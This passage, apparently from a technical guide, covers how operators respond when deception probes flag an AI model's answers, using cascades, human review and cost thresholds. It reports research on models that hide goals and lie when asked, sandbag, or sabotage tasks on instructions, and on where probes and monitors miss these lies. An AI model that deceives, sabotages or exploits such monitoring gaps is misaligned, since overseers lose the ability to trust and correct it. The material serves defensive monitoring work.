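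The second attempt adds 43 correct answers and 18 false ones. All later attempts together add only 10 correct answers and 40 false ones. By then the system has answered nearly all the easy questions, and 48 of the 50 that remain are hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern for programs checked by imperfect tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and later attempts went to harder tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. When the researchers counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, further sampling soon did more harm than good.

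### Errors that the probe keeps missing

In this example, even with unlimited sampling, the system delivers fewer false answers than it would without a probe. But the example assumes that the probe catches 73.2% of false answers on every question, and real misses are often systematic. A probe that misses a false answer once will probably miss it again if the model repeats it.

Suppose that for one question, 60% of samples give a false answer that the probe always flags, 35% give a different false answer that it never flags, and 5% give the correct answer, which it also never flags. The probe catches almost two-thirds of the false samples. But a system that resamples until the probe doesn't flag the answer will deliver the second false answer 88% of the time, because each time it discards the first, it gets another chance to draw the second.

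Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Probes may miss different errors, but with any checker, repeating the check adds almost nothing when the checker consistently misses the error.

Systematic detection helps on some questions. If the probe catches every false answer to a question, sampling will eventually produce a correct answer or nothing at all. The operator can't tell from the scores alone which questions these are. The formula requires the detection rate for false answers to the particular question, and the average rate can be badly misleading. If half of the fresh answers are false and the probe catches only 20% of those, 45% of the answers that pass are false, compared with 21% at the average detection rate.

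The problem is more serious when the model lies, because a model with a reason to lie may do so in nearly every sample, which puts q close to 1. Repeated sampling then selects the lies that the probe fails to detect. If the system logs only the answer it delivers, the operator sees an answer that the probe did not flag and no sign that anything was wrong.

### Limits on regeneration

An operator should therefore cap the number of attempts. In the example above, one retry captures most of the benefit. If the probe also flags the second answer, the system should withhold it, warn the user or defer. The right cap depends on the mix of questions, but a repeated alarm is a sign that the question may be hard for this model.

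The system should also keep a record of the first answer, its score and every later attempt. At the 62% precision calculated earlier for a factual probe, 38% of flagged answers are correct, and replacing them can only do harm or waste effort. The record lets the operator count how many answers regeneration corrected and how many it made wrong, and restore the first answer if a source supports it. Discarding an answer without a better replacement can also lower performance. When Iyengar examined a software agent that made one attempt at each task, filtering its work through a language-model checker reduced the share of tasks it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

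Where possible, a retry should include a relevant source, which can lower q, the share of answers that are false. If a source reduced q from 95% to 20%, the share of false answers among those that pass would fall from 84% to 6% at the same detection rates.

Using a different model to write the new answer can also help, but usually less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems. Mixing the two models improved performance by 1.6 percentage points, whereas the gain would have been about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

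Iyengar used a small set of labelled examples to choose the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule for the number of attempts lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Before turning regeneration on, an operator can run a similar trial on questions with known answers, counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong for each kind of error.

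## Deferring to a second model or a person

If the probe also flags the retry, or if its flag alone is too weak a reason to withhold an answer, the system can pass the case to a larger probe, a language model that reads the text, or a person. Each takes more time or money than the first probe, so the system should send them only cases where a second opinion could change the outcome.

### Two thresholds

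A cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Answers that score below the lower threshold pass, the system acts immediately on those above the upper one, and a more expensive checker, either a second model or a person, decides the rest.

A wider middle band sends more cases to the checker and misses fewer bad ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a band that extends a fixed margin on either side of a decision threshold. The margin has to suit the threshold. Around a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, which may be most of the traffic.

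When lies are rare, there may be no sensible upper threshold. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 is a lie, only 7% of alarms are right. Unless the highest scores are far more reliable than that, the system should send every alarm to the checker before acting.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a checker that sees only the cases the first stage has flagged. If the two make their mistakes independently, their rates multiply:

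combined detection rate = t₁ · t₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ · f₂

Suppose the probe detects 73.2% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, and the checker confirms 80% of the real lies it receives and 5% of the honest answers. Together they detect 58.6% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.05%. In a million answers containing 1,000 lies, they raise 586 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so adding the checker increases precision from 7% to 54%. However, the checker wrongly clears 146 lies that the probe caught, so the two together miss more lies than the probe alone.

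The gain from a second model depends on its errors being independent of the first model's, and two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a checker that differs meaningfully from the first model, such as a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

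### Google's cascade for cyberattack requests

The best-documented cascade screens requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues designed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work. The probe reads only the user's request, not the model's answer, so its error rates don't show how well a truthfulness probe would perform. The design is still useful for checking answers.

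The researchers tested for false alarms on ordinary traffic and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They tested for misses on several kinds of attack. To choose a threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the error rates on a separate validation set:

weighted error = Σ w · e / Σ w

Here e is the error rate on one dataset and w is its weight. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on the lookalike security questions. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests.

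The table compares the selected probe's false positive rates with those of two language models prompted to detect attacks. The last row also includes misses.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary requests with very long context | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Lookalike security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
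| Lookalike conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

A rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary short requests. The weights strongly affect this rate. When the researchers gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the same probe design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short requests, but its miss rate on plain short attacks rose from 8.58% to 16.71%. Long inputs can also cause more false alarms. One design flagged 1.12% of ordinary short requests but 82.14% of ordinary requests with very long context.

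To find the best pair of thresholds for the cascade, the researchers start with the larger model judging every request. They then hand requests at the two ends of the probe's ranking back to the probe, which passes the lowest scores and flags the highest. Each transfer changes the total error by:

added error = probe's error − larger model's error

The method first makes the transfers that add the least error per call saved. Some transfers reduce the error because the probe is right where the larger model is wrong. The best band need not be symmetrical around a single threshold.

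The resulting cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of cases in which the cascade called Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the cost better, because if requests were of similar length, calling Flash for 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as calling it for all of them. Calling Flash more often increased the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

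The evidence that the cascade saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers tried many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best result look slightly better than it would on new data. The safer conclusion is that the cascade roughly matched the larger model with a small fraction of the compute. Miss rates were much higher on hostile prompts, which a later section covers.

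### What the second checker can see

Google's second model reads the same request as the probe, and that text usually contains enough to judge it, but a lie may leave no evidence in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood, and then tested both situations.

About three-quarters of FIBS consists of existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The reply can therefore be honest or deceptive whether or not the earlier answer was honest. Most of the rest comes from deception games, instructions to lie and dishonest personas. In nearly every case, the transcript establishes the relevant fact, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

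They then used the probes to catch sabotage by agents. In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, an agent worked on a user's task, and in half the runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the system added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No." and "Yes." The text monitors read the user's task and the agent's visible actions but not its reasoning or secret instructions.

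On SHADE-Arena, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73.0% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards. Across SHADE-Arena and a second benchmark, BashArena, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor based on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The table compares the best probe on SHADE-Arena with the best of the commercial monitors, which used Claude and GPT models.

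| Monitored agent | Probe, 1% false positives | Commercial monitor, 1% | Probe, 5% false positives | Commercial monitor, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | No usable threshold | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | No usable threshold | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

At a 5% false positive rate, a commercial monitor beat the best probe on two of the three agents. The missing results at 1% are partly due to the providers' safety filters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge about 5% of the harmless steps, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest suspicion score, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest score to too many harmless steps to reach 1%. An operator who wants to use a commercial model as the second stage should measure how often it refuses to judge the operator's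 own cases.

These results concern agents that had been told to sabotage and monitors that could not read the agents' reasoning. They show that a text monitor can be a strong second stage when the misconduct consists of visible actions. They also show again that detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. On BashArena with Qwen3.5-397B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and Haiku caught 35%.

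In the earlier test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A model or person reading only the transcripts would have to give both organisms the same verdict.

The context of the check also matters. One model organism had a hidden goal only when serving enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to those customers at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the "free-tier" persona believes it has no hidden goal. Another organism deliberately underperformed in mathematics. When it denied this, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it was 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

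A second activation check should run on the original conversation, including its system prompt, because a lower score in a clean conversation would be ambiguous. The alarm may have been wrong, or the persona that lied may no longer be active.

A text monitor cannot clear an alarm about hidden belief, because a lie may leave no sign in the transcript. If the disputed statement concerns a public fact, the monitor can look it up, but the monitor must not share the model's error. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers, because they assumed that other models from China would not flag the false ones. Even a correct verdict on the fact does not show whether the model believed what it said.

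For alarms about belief, the second stage also needs to read activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a sequence of probes that take increasing amounts of compute, with the system running the larger ones only when needed. An operator could start with a linear probe and follow it with one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger designs, which has about 7 million parameters for Qwen3.5-397B. The two probes may make the same mistakes, so the operator should test them together. The operator could also compare the model's own probabilities for an admitting and a denying reply. Across eight model organisms, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the larger probe's 0.908.

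### Giving the probe's score to a text monitor

The system can also show the monitor the probe's score with the transcript. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues proposed judging deception probes by how much this helps. Their measure, the black-to-white boost, is a monitor's performance with the probe's scores minus its performance without them. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that probes match or beat text monitors on many tasks.

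A probe with a high AUROC can have a boost close to zero, because it may only repeat what the monitor can already read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that access to a model's internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript is enough to determine the answer. It also reports that on AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, tools that used only the models' text did better than tools that read activations. Some tools that worked alone failed when an investigating model had to use them.

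Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, added four measures of output confidence to a probe on Qwen3-8B and tested it on financial questions. The probe's AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.786 to 0.794. The confidence measures came from the same model as the activations, so they may have added little new information. An independent monitor with a search tool could add more.

A monitor's activations may also contain information that its verdict leaves out. In *A False Average* (2026), two language models judged whether programs were legitimate solutions or disguised cheating. Their stated verdicts had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.69, while probes on their activations reached 0.94 and 0.98. For the ambiguous programs, the study could not establish whether the monitors recognized the cheating internally or the probes picked up something else. An operator who runs an open-weight monitor can still test whether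 a probe works better than the monitor's written verdict.

The monitor's prompt should state what the probe was trained to detect and, as with warnings to users, give the precision measured on past alarms instead of a raw score. The system should record the monitor's verdict before revealing the probe's result. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether the monitor found its own evidence or simply deferred to the probe.

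### How many cases people can review

People can investigate in ways that a fixed check cannot, but even a modest alarm rate can produce more cases than they can review. In the earlier example, a million answers produce 10,722 alarms, which take about 894 hours to review at five minutes each. A service that gives a million answers a day would need 149 reviewers, each doing six hours of careful review a day. The text checker described above would reduce the number of cases to about 1,085, which would need 15 or 16 reviewers.

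A queue also grows well before reviewers are fully occupied. If cases arrive at random and the time they take varies in the way standard queueing theory assumes, the average time from arrival to decision is:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases a reviewer can complete per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. If a reviewer can complete 12 cases an hour, a decision takes an average of 20 minutes, including time in the queue, when 9 cases arrive per hour, and an hour when 11 arrive. Someone in a live chat is unlikely to wait even 20 minutes.

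When reviewers can check only a fixed number of answers, the system can rank answers by probe score and send them the most suspicious ones. Wang tested this on 6,105 questions about company filings, of which Qwen3-8B got about 30% wrong. Reviewing the top 20% of answers caught 45% of the errors when they were ranked by probe score and 37% when they were ranked by the model's own assessment. Reviewing a random 20% caught 20%. Among errors that the model repeated in all eight further attempts, ranking by probe score caught 40% and ranking by self-assessment caught 23%.

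Out of 1,000 such answers, reviewers would read 200 and find 135 errors. The other 800 would still contain 166 errors, a rate of 21%. The ranking uses reviewers' time well, but it leaves too many errors to treat the remaining answers as safe. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 38% of errors and the self-assessment 36%, so the probe's advantage depends on the model. It also depends on the task, since moving a probe between two sets of financial questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

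For agents, one case should cover a whole task because, as Gao points out, people spend review time per task. If five steps of one task raise alarms and the system opens a case for each, several reviewers may reconstruct the same events separately.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that neither better models nor more reviewers limit the growth of review work. A better model may make fewer errors per answer but attract more use, while extra reviewers only raise capacity. AI checking still leaves work for the accountable person. The paper proposes capping the work admitted to review in each period. The operator then has to decide in advance what happens to an alarm that arrives when the queue is full. Withholding the answer is the safer default for a drug dose or a payment, and a warning may be enough for a film recommendation.

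Agreement between two models can settle some cases, but it is more reliable for some kinds of cases than others. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that agreement between two models was relatively reliable when they judged that a patient could manage at home, but not when they judged that a patient urgently needed a clinician. The study recommends sending disagreements to a person. An operator can likewise measure how reliable agreement is for each type of alarm before letting it replace human review.

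### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the answer and the probe's alarm can add little. The case file should contain the full conversation, including the system prompt and any tool results, with the suspect passage marked. It should include every earlier attempt at the answer, the sources consulted, and the results of asking the question again in a neutral setting. If the alarm concerns honesty, the file should also show how the probe scores honest answers on the same subject. It should give the alarm's measured precision, so that the reviewer knows whether to expect a real problem in one of every two flagged cases or one of every 14.

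Extra context can change a reviewer's verdict. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model label agents' steps as sabotage or harmless, and used a stronger model with the full transcript to settle disputed labels. In one set of 28 disputed steps, the first model agreed with the stronger one 7 times when it saw only the step and 14 times when it also saw the agent's reasoning. The stronger model can be wrong too, but this result is a good reason to give the reviewer the agent's reasoning when the system has it.

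Reading the transcript won't settle whether the model believes something other than what it said, because a person sees the same words as a text monitor. The reviewer needs permission to run further tests, such as giving the model a task that depends on the disputed fact. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell". If they have to choose between "lie" and "honest", their guesses will be recorded as facts, and the operator may later use them to set a threshold.

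Reviewers can also become too trusting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes people who stop forming their own view of a task and approve requests by reflex. Showing reviewers the second model's conclusion first may encourage this, so the system could hide it until they have recorded a first judgement.

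Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often reviewers overrule the system. When the load is too high, the operator should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff. They also recommend slipping known errors into the queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The planted cases should arrive at normal working speed, because a reviewer with unlimited time may do much better than one with a full queue.

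### Review before release or afterwards

Review before release can prevent harm, but it causes delay. It suits an agent about to make a payment or delete a file, and written work that isn't needed within minutes, such as a medical letter. The system can prepare the action without carrying it out. Reid and colleagues stress that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo prepared actions. If no one reviews the case in time, the system should not treat the lack of a response as approval.

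In an ordinary chat, the system usually has to respond to the alarm immediately and leave human review for later. By reviewing logs, the operator can send a correction, measure how often alarms are right and find faults that recur across many conversations, though this can't undo a decision the user has already made. For example, a reviewer who might treat one invented court case as a slip can recognize a problem that the operator can fix when 30 come from the same prompt template.

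Logs also let the operator look for errors that the probe missed. If 20% of answers contain an error and the probe detects 73.2% of them at a 1% false positive rate, about 6% of the unflagged answers are wrong, and a random sample of a few hundred will reveal this. If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the same detection rate leaves about one lie in 3,700 unflagged answers. A sample of that size will probably contain none, so the operator has to rely on planted examples and user reports.

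Review by a second model or a person exposes private conversations. In the example with a million answers, if every alarm went straight to people, they would read about 10,000 honest answers and the conversations around them. If a text checker screened the alarms first, people would read about 500 of them. The checker would still process all 10,000, and if it belongs to another company, those conversations leave the operator's systems.

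The operator should tell users that people may read flagged conversations. It should also limit who can open them, record each access and delete the files after a fixed period. Removing personal details that the reviewer doesn't need helps protect users' privacy, and Kramár and colleagues removed personal details from the user traffic in their tests. If the probe has flagged a name or date, the reviewer needs to see it, but the system can hide other personal details until the reviewer asks for them.

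## Choosing among the responses by cost

Every response to an alarm can be a mistake. Passing a false answer may harm the user, withholding a correct one deprives the user of help, and a review takes time even when it finds nothing wrong. An operator who measures these losses on a single scale can calculate which response has the lowest expected loss.

Let p be the probability that a flagged answer is bad, which is the alarm's precision for that kind of answer. Let L be the harm of releasing a bad answer, W the cost of withholding a good one, D the cost of a review, and e the share of bad answers that the reviewer misses. The expected costs are:

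passing = pL

withholding = (1 − p)W

deferring = D + peL

Only the ratios between the costs affect the choice, so the unit can be anything. If the unit is dollars, D = 2 is the cost of a five-minute review at $24 an hour.

The table uses W = 5, D = 2 and e = 10%. Its two values of p are the precisions calculated earlier for a probe with a 73.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, when one answer in 1,000 is bad and when one in five is.

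| p | L | Pass | Withhold | Defer | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 100 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 | Defer |
| 6.8% | 10 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 | Pass and log |
| 94.8% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | Withhold |

Setting the formulas equal gives the values of p at which the best response changes. Deferring costs less than passing when p exceeds D / ((1 − e)L), and withholding costs less than deferring when p exceeds (W − D) / (W + eL). With L = 10, the system should pass answers with p below 22%, defer those between 22% and 50%, and withhold the rest. With L = 100, the limits fall to 2.2% and 20%. The upper limit falls because the reviewer misses a tenth of the bad answers, and each miss does more harm when L is larger.

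These limits are the two thresholds of a cascade, expressed as probabilities. The operator can convert them into probe scores by checking how often past alarms in each score range were right.

If no reviewer is available, the system should withhold the answer once p exceeds W / (W + L), which is 33% for L = 10 and 4.8% for L = 100. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any choice between acting and holding back, and reports that language models without special training fail to apply it even when they have all the information.

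The expected cost of a warning is p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)V, where h is the share of the harm it prevents and V is the cost of a needless warning. Suppose L is 10 and the warning prevents 10% of the harm, in line with the small effects that most experiments have found. At p = 6.8%, warning then has a lower expected cost than passing the answer only if V is below about 0.07, roughly a seventieth of the cost of withholding a good answer.

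### Chow's rule and learning to defer

This kind of comparison goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. When the print was poor, the machine could name the character or reject it. Chow gave a weight to every possible error, rejection and correct reading, and had the machine make the decision with the lowest expected weight. The weights could differ between errors, since reading a 4 as an asterisk might matter less than reading it as a 9.

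The rule is best known from Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The machine rejects a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

A rejected character goes to a second scan or to a person. If a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs 2 and an error costs 10, then t is 0.2 and the machine names a character only when its probability of being correct is at least 80%. The same rule applies to the choice between passing and deferring when the reviewer never misses a bad answer (e = 0), because passing then costs 10p and deferring costs 2.

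Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when t is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps operators, who have to estimate p from a sample. The earlier sample of 200 alarms, for example, put p between about 4% and 11%. Across that whole interval, deferring is the best response if L = 100, and passing is the best if L = 10. The operator needs to check more alarms only if the interval includes a value of p at which the best response changes.

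A biased estimate is a bigger problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator can do something similar by estimating p separately for each major topic and language.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer" to account for this. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain judgement.

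In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that, if all errors cost the same, the best system defers only when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for an added cost each time the system consults the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as α times the expert's error plus β. With α = L and β = D, the expected cost of deferring is D + peL, since pe is the probability that the answer is bad and the reviewer misses it.

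The best response can therefore depend on e. At p = 6.8% and L = 100, deferring has the lowest cost only if the reviewer misses fewer than 39% of the bad answers. A pharmacist who looks up a dose should easily manage that. Someone who has to judge from a transcript alone whether the model believed its answer may not, in which case withholding has a lower cost. A reviewer who mistakenly blocks a share g of the good answers also adds (1 − p)gW to the cost of deferring, or about 0.2 here when g is 5%.

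If a system tells the model the costs and lets it decide when to ask for help, the result may depend on which model is used. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked it to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. The estimated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which mostly escalated even when they were very likely to be right.

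Stating the costs helped some models more than others. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, it chose the lower-cost action 63.9% of the time, up from 62.0%. Extended reasoning raised this to 78.8%. Training on worked examples of the calculation raised it to almost 100%, but when no accuracy was stated, the trained model generated its own figure and its score fell to about 84%. The calculation takes one line of code, so an operator has little reason to leave it to the model.

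### When regeneration is worthwhile

Let r be the chance that regeneration turns a bad answer into a good one, b the chance that it turns a good answer into a bad one, and G its cost. If the system releases the new answer, the expected cost is:

regenerating = p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)bL + G

This is less than the cost of passing when:

pr > (1 − p)b + G/L

At p = 6.8%, the flagged answers include almost 14 good ones for every bad one. The rescue rate therefore has to be more than about 14 times the break rate, even if G is zero. In Goel and colleagues' test, redoing a step rescued 21 answers and broke 16, which falls far short of that.

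Regeneration must also cost less than the other responses. Suppose r is 30%, b is 1% and G is zero. At p = 6.8% and L = 100, regenerating costs 5.7, which is less than passing (6.8) but much more than deferring (2.7).

At p = 94.8% and L = 10, the cost of withholding is only 0.3, so regeneration would have to correct about 97% of the wrong answers to match it, even if it never made a correct answer wrong. That requirement is somewhat too strict because it ignores the value of giving the user a correct answer instead of none. If a correct answer is worth W, the required correction rate falls to about 65%. Supplying a reliable source might achieve this for some factual questions, but asking the model again probably won't.

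### Estimating the costs and the stakes

Companies already price some of these costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a content moderation system should send a model's decision to a person for review. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly rate, and estimated the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

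If reviewers catch every error, a review at that price is worthwhile only when the model's decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The study's cost formula would set the limit at 32% because it counts the same loss twice, adding the cost of each missed error and subtracting the cost of each caught one. An operator should count each loss once and include harm to users, which lost revenue may not reflect.

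The harm L varies from one conversation to the next, and asking a person to judge it would take as long as a review. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that uses little compute to estimate whether the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice can. An operator would use this probe to set L and a truthfulness or deception probe to set p, because the first doesn't estimate whether the answer is false.

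GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training conversations. The researchers' preferred design learns two lists of weights, one to score each token and the other to set how much each token counts. They tested it on six datasets that included medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and tool use. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter monitor uses.

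At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues consider this too weak for a system whose false alarms directly affect users, but they see the probe as a useful first filter with a looser threshold. A loose threshold is reasonable here because the system needs to estimate the stakes only for answers that another probe has already flagged, and overestimating the stakes leads at worst to an unnecessary review.

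Suppose L is 100 in a high-stakes conversation and 10 in any other. At p = 6.8%, deferring is better than passing when the expected harm exceeds 32.5, which means the conversation has more than a 25% chance of being high-stakes. The probe's raw scores are poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.25 may not mean a 25% chance. The operator needs labelled conversations from its own service to find the score that does. It can also train the probe on such conversations, and adding as few as 32 improved the probe's performance.

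Single words can skew the stakes probe's rating. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious case. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded conversations with ambiguous stakes, so the probe will probably do worse on ordinary traffic. For an agent, the operator can often use ordinary software, which is simpler and can recognise a command that deletes files or sends money.

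### Default responses for three cases

An operator can work out the responses in advance, so the system only has to look them up when an alarm occurs. The examples in the table below are a trivia answer, a medication dose, and an agent about to delete a folder after reporting that it contains only duplicates. The costs are illustrative, and the last three columns give the default response at three levels of precision.

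| Flagged answer | L | W | D | e | p = 7% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% | Pass and log | Warn | Withhold |
| Medication dose | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2% | Hold for a pharmacist | Withhold and refer to a pharmacist | Withhold and refer to a pharmacist |
| Deletion, no backup | 500 | 20 | 2 | 10% | Pause for approval | Block | Block |
| Deletion, with backup | 5 | 20 | 2 | 10% | Proceed and log | Pause for approval | Block |

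Reviewing a trivia answer costs more than the answer is worth, so the system never defers. At p = 50%, passing and withholding both cost 0.5. A warning that prevents 10% of the harm and costs 0.05 when unnecessary lowers the total only slightly, to about 0.48. If the model can search for a source at low cost, regenerating the answer may be better than any of these.

For the medication dose, passing costs 70 even when only 7% of alarms are right, compared with 11.4 for a pharmacist's review. If no pharmacist is available, the system should withhold the dose, at a cost of 18.6, and tell the user where to get it. W applies only if the user can wait. In an emergency, withholding a correct answer could do as much harm as releasing a wrong one, so the system should direct the user to emergency services immediately.

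The two deletion rows differ only in L. At p = 7%, passing the command without a backup costs 35 and reviewing it costs 5.5, while passing it with a backup costs 0.35. Copying the folder first is therefore better than any response to the original command if the copy costs less than about 5. Operators should look for such ways to reduce the harm before they spend more on reviews or a better probe.

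A system running an agent also has more than one chance to defer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats each step as a choice between escalating to a stronger model and continuing to gather evidence. The system can reasonably wait while the agent is only reading files, but it has to decide before the agent deletes them.

### Costs and evidence outside the comparison

Some harms have no obvious price in wages or sales figures, such as an injury, a reviewer reading a private conversation, or a system refusing one group of users more often than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that the choice of costs depends on how people value the consequences. The operator can instead calculate the ratio of costs at which the decision would change. At p = 6.8% and e = 10%, deferring costs less than passing if releasing a bad answer costs more than about 16 times as much as a review. Most people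 could say, without putting a figure on the harm, that a wrong dose of a dangerous drug exceeds that ratio.

The comparison can also mislead if errors are correlated. A reviewer who misses 10% of bad answers overall may miss most of the convincing ones, so the operator should measure e on the kinds of bad answer that the probe flags. Similarly, if a faulty source leads the model to give 1,000 people the same wrong dose, a reviewer who trusts that source will probably approve all 1,000. The operator should treat these answers as a single case with 1,000 times the harm, which justifies a much more careful review.

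L covers only the harm from the flagged answer, but an alarm can also be evidence about the model's other answers. A single unexamined alarm is very weak evidence, because a probe with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 of every million answers even from a completely honest model. The evidence is much stronger if the model gives the true answer in neutral settings, acts on it in other tasks, and had nothing in its prompt to explain the false one.

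Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new version of a model has learned to lie about some subject, and that such a version is 20 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a falsehood that meets all these conditions. Finding one such falsehood raises the odds that the new version has learned to lie from 1:99 to 20:99, or from 1% to about 17%.

When there is credible evidence that the model knowingly said something false, the operator should therefore investigate the model as well as respond to the answer. It should save the conversation, the activations and the model version, search the logs for similar answers that the probe did not flag, and test the model on related subjects. In the meantime, it can require human approval for the actions where a lie would do the most harm. Even a harmless falsehood is worth investigating. A lie about a film's release date has an L close to zero, but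 it can be as strong a sign of a dishonest model as a lie about a drug.

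## Users who try to trigger or avoid the probe

How the system responds to an alarm affects how users behave, which the cost comparison doesn't account for. People reword a refused question, try again or complain, and a few deliberately try to avoid or trigger the probe. The best response therefore depends partly on who caused the alarm and why.

### Who causes the alarms

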